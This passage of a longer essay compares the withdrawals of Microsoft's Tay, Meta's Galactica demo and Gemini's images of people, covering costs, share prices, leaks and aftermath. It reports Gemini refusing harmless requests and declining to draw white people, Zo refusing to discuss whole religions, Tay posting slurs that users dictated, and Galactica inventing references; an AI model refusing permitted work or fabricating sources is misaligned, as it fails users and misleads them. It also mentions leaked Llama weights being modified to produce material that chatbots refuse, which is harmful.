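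LeCun did not regard what Greene and others did as testing. In a comment under Gelman's post, he compared it to demanding a ban on kitchen knives because somebody could be stabbed with one. He argued that Galactica was a tool for helping scientists write, and that a fair critic would ask whether it did that efficiently. He also complained that most critics had never used it and were relying on other people's tweets.

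Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied that if Meta wanted people to find weaknesses, then asking for an essay on the benefits of antisemitism was a legitimate way to find one. He agreed that piling on was annoying. I think Gelman has the stronger argument, at least for a demo that was open to everybody. A knife maker doesn't ask the public to look for flaws in the knife, and some people would like to mass-produce antisemitic articles. But LeCun's point about second-hand criticism is fair. Many people who called Galactica dangerous had seen only screenshots of its worst outputs, and they couldn't tell from those how often it was useful.

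The companies' names also attracted testers. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that a less well-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. His example was Stability AI, which had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. If Ng is right, an equally faulty model from a small company could go much longer than these did before anybody examined it closely. Even a famous company's model could have a fault that went unnoticed for a long time if it did not show in the outputs.

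### Who took Galactica down, and why

Nobody disputes that Meta removed the demo because of the reaction to it, but the people involved disagree about who made the decision, what it was meant to achieve and who was to blame for the removal.

LeCun gave the most specific account, within days of the removal. He told the technology site CNET that the team was distraught at "the vitriol on Twitter". In a comment on Gelman's post, he added that the Papers with Code team had made the decision themselves, not public relations, marketing, or even the management of FAIR, the Meta research laboratory where the team worked. He wrote that some of the criticism had been informative, but some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions, and he had felt obliged to defend them.

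A year later, Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had taken the demo down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She described the release as low-key and said that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect. But "low-key" understates the launch, because Meta's chief AI scientist had promoted the demo as a way to generate whole papers.

Both accounts can be partly true, since a team could be upset by the criticism and also come to think that the demo was misleading people. The accounts differ mainly in what they imply about the critics. Pineau's implies that the critics had identified a real problem, which Meta corrected, while LeCun's implies that they had greatly exaggerated the risks and forced a useful demo offline.

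Taylor told Lambert in 2024 that he wasn't sure he was allowed to talk about how the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". He didn't say what those reasons were, but the remark fits badly with LeCun's account, because a team that simply lost heart would have little to keep secret. The remark is too vague to build a theory on, but it is a good reason not to treat either public account as complete.

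Critics blamed the way Meta launched Galactica. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the model had desirable uses even with its flaws, but that Meta should have run serious user studies first and been frank about the undesirable uses. In CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said Meta should have probed the model for hazards before releasing it. He pointed out that Meta's AI division had no safety team, while DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did.

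LeCun had endorsed a tweet telling Marcus that people like him were the reason "we can't have nice things". Gelman objected that Marcus did not work for Meta and had no power to remove anything, and that Meta, one of the biggest companies in the world, had made its own decision. Gelman would have liked the demo to come back so that more people could play with it, and suggested that LeCun raise this with his colleagues.

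Ng admired the research but wished that Meta had tried the Galactica demo with a limited group before opening it to everyone. He thought the researchers deserved less abuse and gave them credit for withdrawing the demo so quickly.

*Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that LeCun and Black were still arguing in August 2024, each accusing the other of having killed Galactica. LeCun argued that ChatGPT had appeared two weeks after Galactica's removal and that scientific publishing had survived and even benefited. Black answered that his criticism had been sincere and blamed LeCun's own promises for the damage. He argued that the public does not distinguish a demo from a product when it comes from Meta with a slick website and a lot of hype. He still thought the removal was right, because it made Galactica a research prototype again.

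ChatGPT's success is good evidence against the direst predictions, such as Marcus's. It is weaker evidence against Black, who complained partly that Galactica invented references while Meta advertised relevant ones. That was true in November 2022, regardless of what happened to science afterwards. By 2023, two senior people on the project's side had conceded much of this. Pineau said that Meta had misjudged expectations, and Taylor wrote that "we should have known better" in a statement that Willison reproduced.

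### The political argument over Gemini

Galactica's critics were mostly academics, but the row over Gemini quickly became part of American party politics. The New York Post, a conservative newspaper, put the story on its cover under the words "History messin'", and House Republicans reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* reported that some users accused the tool of anti-white bias.

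These critics had considerable evidence. Gemini had drawn Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and it had apparently refused to draw white people on request. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) lists both among the reasons for the outrage. The refusals were the more serious charge, because refusing to draw a white family for one user while drawing a Black family for another treats the first user worse. Critics could also reasonably see a political value in Google's tuning for variety, even if Google had not wanted these particular results.

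Google denied it had meant to exclude anybody. Raghavan wrote that the company "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group". Based on Google's statement on the Wednesday, Casey Newton, Platformer's founder, also thought the refusals were a bug and not a policy. He hoped the company would say so explicitly, which it did the next day.

Newton also defended the aim behind the tuning, on much the same grounds as Google. He added that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had likewise been adding gender and racial variety to his own prompts in ChatGPT.

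But he wrote that a chatbot makes "an obvious factual error" when it is asked for German soldiers of the 1930s and shows no white ones, and he wanted companies to loosen their chatbots' restrictions in general. Dave Willner, who had until recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, told him that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. The system would have to depict the past accurately while also showing that not all chief executives today are white men. Willner suspected that Google's staff had lacked the resources to do this in the time available.

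The critics were right about what Gemini produced, and Google admitted this within days. They had less evidence about intent. The most famous pictures count against a plan to favour minorities, since nobody with that aim would choose to draw Black and Asian people as Nazis. They look much more like the result of a rule applied without thought for the subject. The refusals are harder to excuse in this way. Raghavan said the model had become too cautious about harmless requests, but that does not explain why requests for white people would trigger this caution more than others.

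Politics probably affected when Google paused the feature. On Wednesday Google still seemed to think that admitting the problem might be enough. By Thursday the story was on a newspaper cover and had reached members of Congress, and Platformer expected it to come up at a hearing. Google has not said that this is why it paused the feature, but each additional day of embarrassing pictures would have given its opponents more material.

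### What each company switched off

Microsoft could stop Tay without Twitter's help, and did, because Tay's replies came from Microsoft's own program, which posted them through a Twitter account. Tay was also meant to chat on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). In his apology, Lee described Tay as offline and mentioned no exceptions, so Microsoft seems to have stopped it everywhere.

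Meta disabled one function of a website, the box where visitors typed a request and got an article back. The code stayed available, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted. Gelman could not see what pausing the demo meant if researchers could still have the models. In practice, using Galactica again required some skill and a powerful computer, which excluded nearly everybody who had been typing in jokes but hardly inconvenienced laboratories.

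Google's narrower withdrawal was in one way the most awkward of the three, because Google had to refuse some requests and keep answering others, while Microsoft and Meta could refuse them all. A request for "a busy street market" doesn't mention people, but the picture would normally be full of them. Google did not describe how it decided which requests to refuse. But the app could already decline requests, and had been declining too many, so the pause mostly meant extending an existing refusal to cover everybody. This also addressed the charge of unequal treatment, though crudely, since Gemini now refused to draw people of any kind.

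The companies could stop their systems before they had a better model or fully understood what had gone wrong. Stopping a system took only a decision and somebody with access to the servers, while fixing it might take weeks or months. Lee wrote on Friday, more than a day after Tay had stopped, that Microsoft was still "hard at work" on the weakness. Raghavan was promising extensive tests of a version that did not yet exist.

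The companies also had nobody to consult. No customer had a contract for Tay, and the planned integration of Galactica into Overleaf had not happened, so Meta did not have to break a feature in another company's product. Because the systems were hosted, the companies could switch them off without users' cooperation. The only step left to another company was turning off the separate Galactica widget on Hugging Face.

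## What the withdrawals cost

By the time Microsoft, Meta and Google withdrew Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images of people, screenshots had spread online and most of the embarrassment had already happened. That embarrassment was a cost of the failures. The cost of a withdrawal is only what it added, compared with leaving the system on from that moment. People often confuse the two costs because they occur in the same week and appear in the same news stories.

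Measuring the cost of a withdrawal therefore requires estimating what the company would have lost by leaving the system running. At the rate Tay was posting, another day online could have put 144,000 more tweets under Microsoft's name, and Microsoft would have earned nothing from them. Microsoft could instead have paid about nine readers at a time to approve each tweet before Tay posted it, which would have cost roughly $6,500 a day, assuming a wage of $30 an hour. It could easily have afforded this, but the money would have gone toward protecting the company from its own experiment.

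The cost of repairs also came mostly from the failure rather than the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that Sundar Pichai told Google's staff that teams were working "around the clock" on Gemini's biased answers and already saw substantial improvement on many prompts. Google would have had to do that work even if Gemini had kept drawing people.

Withdrawing a product can save a company money if keeping it available would lose the company more than stopping. All three companies probably saved money this way, at least in the first few days. But the same decision can take something useful away from users.

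### A formula with invented numbers

The formula below is an illustration, not an established method. It counts losses to the maker and to the system's dependents, meaning the people, firms and programs whose work or habits a shutdown would disrupt.

> cost = days offline × (revenue lost per day + dependents × daily loss each) + dependents × cost of switching each + penalties and lost market position

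Suppose one company withdraws a free demo that nobody depends on, and another withdraws a paid service that customers have built into 10,000 applications. Both stay offline for 30 days. Every number here is invented.

| Term | Free demo | Paid service |
|---|---|---|
| Days offline | 30 | 30 |
| Revenue lost per day | $0 | $500,000 |
| Dependents | 0 | 10,000 |
| Daily loss for each dependent | none | $300 |
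| Cost of switching for each dependent | none | $8,000 |
| Penalties and lost market position | $1 million | $25 million |
| **Total** | **$1 million** | **$210 million** |

For the demo, the first two parts of the formula are zero, leaving the $1 million the company thinks it lost in feedback and publicity. For the paid service, 30 × ($500,000 + 10,000 × $300) comes to $105 million. Switching adds 10,000 × $8,000, or $80 million, and the last term adds $25 million.

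How the cost grows over time matters more than the total. Withdrawing the demo would still cost $1 million if it stayed offline for a year, so its maker can take its time investigating the fault. The paid service's maker and customers together lose another $3.5 million every day it is offline, which puts the maker under pressure to restore it before understanding what went wrong.

A fallback is whatever users can turn to when the system is gone, such as an older version or another product. It makes the other terms in the formula smaller, so it has no separate term. If the 10,000 applications could move to a similar model for $500 each, and lost only $30 a day in the meantime, the total would drop from $210 million to $54 million.

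The formula overstates customers' losses because it charges every customer for all 30 days and for switching as well, but a customer who moves to a competitor after a week stops losing $300 a day. It also counts the same money twice if the maker compensates customers for their losses. Finally, it leaves out the harm that the withdrawal prevents, which is usually the reason for withdrawing something.

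### What is known about each case

Hardly any of these terms has a published figure for Tay, Galactica or Gemini's images of people. The evidence is mostly about whether a term was zero.

| | Tay | Galactica's demo | Gemini's images of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | Free | Free |
| Number of users | No figure | No figure | No figure for the feature |
| Contracts | None known | Agreement with Overleaf, not yet in use | None known |
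| Programs built on it | None known | None known | None known |
| Fallback for users | Other chatbots | Search engines; the downloadable model | The rest of Gemini; other image generators |

There is also no sign that any of the companies paid a fine, a refund or a contractual penalty because of the withdrawal.

Tay posted about 96,000 tweets, so it answered at most roughly that many people in public. The real number must have been much lower, since trolls wrote to it repeatedly. Everyone it answered had used it for less than a day, which is hardly long enough to come to rely on a chatbot.

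Microsoft still had Xiaoice, its Chinese chatbot, which had 15 million users. The figure of 40 million that is often reported counts all its followers on the social network Weibo (Fortune, 2016). Xiaoice was a fallback for Microsoft's research programme, but it was no use to an American teenager who had enjoyed talking to Tay. It also couldn't replace the experiment. Peter Lee had wanted to find out whether such a chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", and Xiaoice had learned from a heavily censored internet where, as Fortune pointed out, the authorities would probably have shut down the trolls.

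A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Gizmodo, described Galactica as short-term exploratory research "with no product plans". Taken literally, this would mean Meta lost no market position either. But Ross Taylor's team had an agreement to put the model into Overleaf, so somebody at Meta did have a product in mind. Overleaf's users had never had the feature, so they had nothing to switch from. If the withdrawal ended that plan, which nobody has confirmed, Meta lost a possible product but no existing income. Taylor also told Lambert that "so many people" were using the demo, but gave no number.

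Of the three companies, Google withdrew the smallest part of its product. During the pause, Gemini still answered questions, wrote text and made pictures without people in them. Google charged nothing for the pictures it withdrew, and it has not published any estimate of how many people used the app less because of the pause.

The withdrawals seem to have cost almost no revenue, but the companies lost other things. Microsoft lost its experiment, and Meta's team lost the chance to keep collecting scientists' questions. Journalists and pranksters had supplied many of the questions up to then, so it's hard to know how much useful material would have followed. Nobody has put a monetary value on these losses, so the description "cheap" is tentative.

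### The fall in Alphabet's shares

People cite only one large figure for any of these cases, the fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On Monday 26 February 2024, four days after the Gemini pause, Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% to $138.75. Greek Reporter (2024) put the loss at around $90 billion and called it the second-steepest daily fall in a year. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*, written while the market was still open, put it at more than $70 billion.

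Alphabet fell much further than the market, so something about the company in particular had worried investors. Dow Jones data that Fox Business published later that week showed Alphabet down 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause, while the S&P 500 had lost 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%.

The pause probably didn't cause the 5.4% fall in Alphabet's share price. Google announced it on Thursday morning, so investors had two trading days to react before the weekend. Yet nearly all of the fall came on Monday, and the other days together account for only about 1%. Investors may have reacted late, but by Monday they also had more to react to. Greek Reporter mentions that Gemini had been unable to say whether Elon Musk or Adolf Hitler had had the worse effect on the world. That was a text answer, which the pause didn't address.

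Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, linked the fall to worries about errors and bias. He warned that such problems might make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" just as AI was about to change how people search, which would give competitors an opening. Search is Google's main business, so even a small doubt about its future can take billions off the company's market value. These worries had little to do with the missing pictures, and would have applied at least as strongly if Google had left the feature on and users had kept posting new pictures every day.

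The pause may have contributed, because switching the feature off was an admission that Google had no quick fix, and some investors may have taken that as a bad sign about the quality of its AI. But that same Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected the feature back in the "next couple of weeks".

The shares soon recovered. They were at about $144 before Monday's fall, going by the figures in Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. According to Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*, they reached their low for the year, $131.40, on 6 March, ended the month at $150.93, and finished 2024 up 37%. Part of the recovery came on 18 March, after reports that Apple was considering Gemini for the iPhone, covered in Axios' *Apple, Google stocks jump on reported talks of iPhone/Gemini AI partnership* (2024). This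 was less than four weeks after Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The recovery makes $90 billion a poor estimate of what Google lost, and a much worse one of what the pause cost. The affair may still have done damage, since the shares might have risen further without it. But a fall in market value doesn't belong in the formula, because it is a change in what investors will pay for the company, not money that Google spent or gave up.

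### Six months without pictures of people

Hassabis had estimated that the pause would last a couple of weeks, but it lasted about six months. In May 2024 a news report reposted by News Quantified, a site for stock traders, said a Google spokesperson had confirmed that Gemini's images of people were still turned off on the web and mobile apps. The reporter suspected that the problem was harder to fix than Hassabis had implied, partly because the pictures used to train such models show more white people than others.

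Most of what users lost in those months had worked properly. The fault affected historical scenes and requests for particular ethnic groups, but the pause also blocked ordinary requests, such as Raghavan's examples of football players and a person walking a dog. A teacher who wanted a cartoon of children crossing a road for a worksheet had to use another tool. That was not difficult in 2024, because OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion could both draw people, though the teacher might have had to pay or open another account.

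Small losses like this can add up. Suppose that a million people would each have asked Gemini for one picture of a person a month, and that getting it from another product took five extra minutes. Over six months they would have lost 500,000 hours in total, but each person would have lost only half an hour, and hardly anybody complains to a company about that. The million people and the five minutes are invented figures, and only Google could replace them with real ones.

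This probably helps explain why the pause could last so long. After three weeks, nobody had built a business on Gemini's free pictures of people, so no customers were pressing Google to bring them back. If Google restored the feature too early, it risked another round of embarrassing pictures. Waiting was the safe choice for the company and inconvenienced users only slightly.

### Whether Meta gave up a lead

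OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta took down Galactica's demo. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a VentureBeat article a year later. If the withdrawal lost Meta the chance to reach that audience first, it was one of the most expensive decisions in the industry's history, even though the demo had no customers or contracts.

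Some evidence supports this. Taylor told Lambert that if history were rerun several times, Galactica would have succeeded in some of the runs. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) observed that Meta had been quiet about adding generative AI to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and suggested this was connected to how badly Galactica and BlenderBot 3 had gone. BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot from the previous summer, was sometimes incoherent, offensive or given to conspiracy theories.

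But bad publicity had made the company Fortune described cautious. Meta would have had that publicity whether or not it took the demo down, and probably more of it if it had left the demo up.

In his own account, Taylor also gives several reasons why two or three more weeks online would not have turned Galactica into ChatGPT. He thinks much of ChatGPT's success came from its chat interface, whereas Galactica completed documents. Language models were also not a priority for Meta's management at the time. And he doubts the boom could have started at any big technology company, least of all one that people still associated with the 2016 US election, because it was easier for a smaller company with a less damaged reputation.

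Meta also kept working on language models. It released Llama in February 2023, about three months after withdrawing the Galactica demo, and Taylor went on to work on the Llama models. He described Meta's strategy as letting OpenAI go first and then following with something more open, and he said it had worked. Galactica did make Meta more guarded at first. When somebody asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get Llama, Yann LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

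In the interview, Lambert suggested that Galactica had benefited Meta by giving it an "injection of language model reality", and that the outcry over Gemini had similarly pushed Google to organise its AI teams more seriously. According to Fortune, Meta said that releasing Galactica and BlenderBot 3 had produced useful feedback, which may be true even though companies tend to say such things after a failure.

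The chance that Meta threw away a lead by taking down the Galactica demo was very small, but the prize was so large that even that chance could be worth something. To take an invented example, if the withdrawal removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a business worth $100 billion, the expected loss was $100 million. Nobody can tell whether one in a thousand is too high or too low. The case for calling the withdrawal costless is therefore weak, because this uncheckable loss could be larger than all the checkable costs together, which come out near zero.

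### What researchers lost with Galactica

LeCun complained more about what he saw as scientists' loss of a useful tool than about Meta's prospects. In his comments on *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, he described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" that would suggest the next piece of text, a list of references, a table of results or a formula while the author stayed in charge. The Decoder reported that he also compared it to a car's driving assistant. On this view, the critics had wrongly judged Galactica as if it were meant to do the author's job.

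Some commenters under the same post agreed that the removal was a loss. One, who signed as Isaiah, imagined readers using Galactica to question a paper, asking why it made a certain claim or what would happen with a different example. Developers would have to try many prompts to build such a tool, and he thought a web demo was the ideal place to do it. He expected progress to slow without one.

Another commenter had saved the demo's response to his request for a Wikipedia article on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The response covered how they differ from an older method, why they capture similarities between words, and the names of the two best-known ways of producing them. It is a decent introduction, although it starts referring to itself as a paper rather than an encyclopedia entry.

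Taylor was proudest of abilities that a general chatbot of the time was unlikely to match. Galactica could take a protein's sequence and describe in plain English what the protein does, and Taylor told Lambert that it was really good at this. It could also turn a chemist's shorthand for a molecule into its systematic name, although the team had not specifically optimised it for that.

Critics replied that a tool like this doesn't help if the user can't tell when it is wrong. Michael Black thought Galactica was not even useful as a writing aid. Gizmodo reported that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that Meta had promoted it as a source of facts when it behaved like a fancy version of the game in which autocomplete finishes your sentence. The article on word embeddings, for example, is sound, but only experts can see that, and the people who need it are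 beginners.

Taylor's figures for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, support both sides. Galactica gave the right answer about 48% of the time, but when it was allowed 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was right for 98% of them. Taylor concluded that the model could already solve nearly all the problems and was just unreliable. That makes it a valuable tool for a researcher who can check its answers, for example by running code, but the demo gave the same text box to people who would believe the first answer, which would be wrong more than half the time.

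Andrew Ng partly agreed with both sides. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* he saw potential for "exciting use cases" as well as a risk of large-scale fakery, and said it was not yet clear to him whether such a tool would do more good than harm. He had wanted a limited trial, partly to find out whether the model was useful to anyone outside Meta. That would have produced the evidence that both LeCun and Black lacked. If Ng is right, researchers lost more from the way Meta launched Galactica than from its decision to take it down.

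The Decoder raised a different objection to the removal, that researchers who wanted help with writing would use ordinary language models instead, which might be less accurate about science than Galactica. ChatGPT made this easy within two weeks, so scientists who only wanted help with their prose weren't without it for long, and the removal can't have protected the literature from invented references for long either. Naik reported that Black himself now uses language models in his research. This counts in favour of such tools, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about Galactica in 2022.

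The loss lasted longer for people who wanted Galactica's special features but had no computer powerful enough to run it, such as a chemistry student with a laptop. There is no count of such people, but Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that she was still getting "a lot of requests" for the model. It was available for download at the time, so perhaps some of the people asking didn't know that, or had found that they couldn't use the files as easily as a website.

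Critics and curious people also lost the chance to test Galactica themselves. For the two days the demo was up, anyone who doubted LeCun's claims about it, or Black's, could type in a question and check. Andrew Gelman pointed out that once the demo was gone, people like him who hadn't tried it could judge it only at second hand. He had run into the same problem with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, when one of Google's engineers published edited conversations with it but would not share the raw transcripts or let outsiders send in questions.

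## What stayed in circulation and what returned

Switching off a hosted system stops new output, but people keep what they have already saved, and the system usually stays intact on the maker's computers. Old material from Tay, Galactica and Gemini therefore kept circulating, and each company could still bring its system back, as Microsoft accidentally did with Tay.

### Tay's tweets and "Tay's Law"

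Microsoft deleted most of Tay's worst tweets, but CMSWire's *Microsoft's Twitter Bot From Awfully Sweet to Awful in a Day* noted that internet users had already got hold of them. Fortune (2016) printed a deleted tweet that blamed George W. Bush for the 9/11 attacks and praised Hitler. Snopes preserved Tay's farewell, "c u soon humans need sleep now".

When Microsoft deleted the original threads, it also deleted some of the best evidence that users had dictated the tweets, since many screenshots left out the dictation.

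The story about Tay that stayed in circulation was worse than the facts. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) reports on far-right message boards and publications monitored from April to July 2023. Seven years after Tay, their users were still citing "Tay's Law", the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will inevitably become a white supremacist. Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, used a version of it to argue that technology companies keep shutting down AI systems for turning right-wing and now spend billions to prevent this.

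On this view, the withdrawal is itself evidence that Tay had discovered something forbidden, because a company would have no other reason to switch it off. Leaving Tay on would hardly have helped Microsoft, since believers would have seen any repair as censorship. But Microsoft could have explained the "repeat after me" command. A bot posting whatever a stranger dictates is not evidence of where advanced AI naturally leads. Koblentz-Stenzler rejects the law but attributes Tay's behaviour to users manipulating its "active learning mechanism", a stronger claim than the surviving evidence supports.

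Gab later launched several chatbots, including one called Tay that used the original's picture. There is no sign that it contained any of Microsoft's code. The name and picture were enough to imitate Tay, and Microsoft could not switch the imitation off.

### Tay's accidental return

Tay was tweeting again on 30 March 2016, five days after Peter Lee's apology. Microsoft told reporters that staff had "inadvertently activated" it on Twitter during testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016).

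This time Tay mostly repeated one sentence, "You are too fast, please take a rest". Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggested that this was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote to Tay too often. If so, the loop probably began when Tay sent the warning to its own account. Tay would have processed the warning as another incoming message from a sender writing too fast, which triggered the same warning again.

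*Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that the messages came several times a second and filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both the sender and the recipient, but Tay was replying to itself, so its replies went to all its followers.

ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* cites Russell Thomas's count of over 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. That is about 280 a minute, nearly three times Tay's average rate on its first day. Some people who unfollowed Tay reported that they kept getting its tweets until they blocked the account. Microsoft made the account private and began deleting tweets, and the total on its profile fell from 100,000 to 98,900 while ZDNet prepared its report.

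Thomas suspected a hack because the new tweets looked nothing like the old ones. HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* calls his evidence "pretty compelling". The Independent's *TayTweets* adds that the account had gone from private to public that morning, which would mean somebody had changed more than one setting.

Microsoft's explanation is still more likely. A canned sentence stuck in a loop would look different from Tay's conversation, and a hacker who could reach 200,000 followers would probably have posted something more offensive than a request to rest. Microsoft had blamed outsiders for the first failure, so it had little reason to make up a mistake of its own to explain the second.

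The accident was possible because Microsoft had paused Tay without dismantling it. Staff were still working on the program, and it could still post to the public account. Pausing a system allows its maker to restart it as soon as it is ready, but a careless test can also undo the withdrawal.

Microsoft could easily have guarded against a test reaching the public by cancelling Tay's permission to post to Twitter and testing it on a private account with no followers. Somebody would then have had to restore the permission deliberately before Tay could post publicly, and Microsoft could have required a second person to approve that step. Microsoft has not explained which precautions it had taken before the test reached the public.

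The second switch-off took about 15 minutes instead of several hours, because Microsoft had already decided that Tay shouldn't be online. A hosted system can still do a lot in 15 minutes, and Microsoft was still working on the faults behind the original withdrawal. By luck, Tay got stuck on a harmless sentence, though it also posted one tweet about smoking cannabis in front of the police.

### Zo, the replacement

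Microsoft said it would release Tay again once it had made the bot safe, but it has never publicly tried. In December 2016 it launched another chatbot, Zo, on the messaging service Kik. Zo later became available on other services, including Facebook Messenger and GroupMe.

Microsoft made Zo much more cautious. It refused to discuss the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, however innocent the mention, but it would talk about Christianity. Critics reasonably objected that this was a form of bias. The caution also didn't work reliably. In July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was "very violent" in a conversation about healthcare, and the same month it called Windows spyware.

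Zo's mistakes did not lead to an overnight withdrawal like Tay's. They mostly appeared in one-to-one conversations, and no crowd had found a command that made Zo post slogans in public. Microsoft retired Zo service by service between March and September 2019.

### What remained of Galactica

Meta removed the easiest way to use Galactica when it paused the demo, but it left available everything someone would need to run the model independently. On 19 November 2022, two days after the demo went down, a member of the Lean community's forum for people who write computer-checked proofs posted the news with the words "but models still available" and a link to Meta's code (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2022).

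The same archive preserves some of the demo's output, including a description of a video game about an alien called Rex whose powers resemble those of "a liquid tensor". Someone had presumably asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Lean users had checked a difficult mathematical proof by computer.

Meta had released Galactica in three forms, and the code and the weights had separate licences:

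| Part | What it contains | Licence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A small program for loading and prompting the models | Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use | Still installable in July 2026 |
| Weights | Five models, from 125 million to 120 billion weights | CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use | Largest model still downloadable in July 2026 |
| Demo | A text box on Meta's website | None | Offline since 17 November 2022 |

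The repository record of Papers with Code's *galai* (2022) shows that the team created it on launch day and last changed it in March 2023, about three and a half months after pausing the demo. Other users had made 276 forks, which are copies of the code under their own accounts. Its package takes up less than 28 kilobytes because the weights are separate files.

Galactica's release is as hard to reverse legally as it is technically. Under a Creative Commons licence such as CC BY-NC, the owner can stop offering the work but cannot cancel the permission of people who already have it, as long as they follow the conditions. Even if Meta deleted every file it controlled, anyone who had downloaded Galactica could lawfully keep using and sharing it for non-commercial purposes.

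The team also seems to have made the downloadable models easier to use after the pause. An early copy of Papers with Code's *galai*, which one user saved, still has a line directing visitors to the demo. The later instructions omit that line and add advice on asking questions, summarising text and extracting scientific terms. They include a warning that Galactica needs carefully worded prompts because it was not trained to follow instructions.

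The later instructions also show the model's mistakes more openly than the launch publicity did. In one example, the user gives the model the chemical shorthand for glycine, a simple amino acid, and asks for its systematic name. The model's answer is wrong and is marked as wrong. In another, the user asks for the mass of an object pushed by a given force, and the model starts solving a different problem, but there is no warning about this error.

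Members of the team also kept maintaining the page that hosted the weights. The edit history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that a user called mkardas, evidently Marcin Kardas, one of Galactica's main developers, helped to add a logo on 6 December. It would be odd to do this for a model Meta was trying to withdraw, so Meta clearly saw the demo as the problem and was content for the model to remain in use.

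Using the weights took more effort than using the demo, but less than people might assume. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest model needs about 240 gigabytes of memory, and therefore a server with several expensive processors. The smallest needs about a quarter of a gigabyte and fits on an ordinary laptop, though it is much less capable. On 2 December 2022, Better Programming published *How To Run Meta's New AI System 'Galactica' in a Python Environment*, a guide by a programmer for readers who wanted to try it themselves.

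Others hosted Galactica or built on it. A Hugging Face employee, lewtun, made an unofficial web demo called *galactica-demo*, which later stopped working because of a software error. Microsoft's cloud catalogue listed the smallest model as *facebook-galactica-125m*, in an entry last updated in May 2023.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute made one descendant, *GALPACA 30B (large)*, published on Hugging Face, from Galactica's second-largest model. The institute trained it on the 52,000 instructions and answers that Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had used in *Alpaca* to train a small Llama model for less than $600. The extra training took about six hours on sixteen processors, which would have cost less than $200 at an assumed $2 per processor per hour.

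This gave Galactica training to follow instructions, one of the things it had lacked at launch, without any work by Meta. But the repair was partial. One sample prompt on GALPACA's page tells the model to answer as a scientist, "citing specific papers whenever possible", and the answer explains Maxwell's equations without citing anything. That is safer than inventing references, but it leaves part of the request unmet. The page recorded 1,202 downloads in a month. Anyone who wanted to remove a safeguard could have trained the weights further in the same way.

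The Galactica demo never returned. In an update on 18 November 2022, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun had called the project "paused", and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* said Meta would presumably bring it back after improving it. In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, the website run by the team that had built Galactica. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, visitors to the old address ended up at Hugging Face, which still hosts Galactica's weights.

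### Llama's application form

Meta tried to keep more control over Llama, its next language model, by making researchers apply for the weights. It released Llama on 24 February 2023. VentureBeat reported that about a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, the message board whose users had baited Tay.

The link was a torrent, according to Koblentz-Stenzler. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Far-right users were soon sharing tutorials and modified models, some intended to produce material that commercial chatbots refuse to write.

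An application form controls who gets the weights from Meta, but not who gets them from an approved applicant, so a single leak was enough to undo the restriction. Suppose Meta approves 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance that at least one person leaks them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why careful vetting can fail even if nearly everybody is trustworthy.

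The form may still have been useful, because it gave Meta a record of the people it had approved and made clear that Llama was for research, which Meta had failed to do with Galactica. But it could not keep the weights within that group. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use, so the leak evidently didn't persuade the company to restrict access to its models more tightly.

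Alpaca, the small model built on Llama, lost its public demo, as Galactica had. Taori and colleagues published the model and demo 17 days after Llama's release and later disabled the demo, partly because of the hosting costs. They had also published the code, so Georgia Tech could use the Alpaca data on Galactica even though both demos had gone.

### The return of Gemini's people

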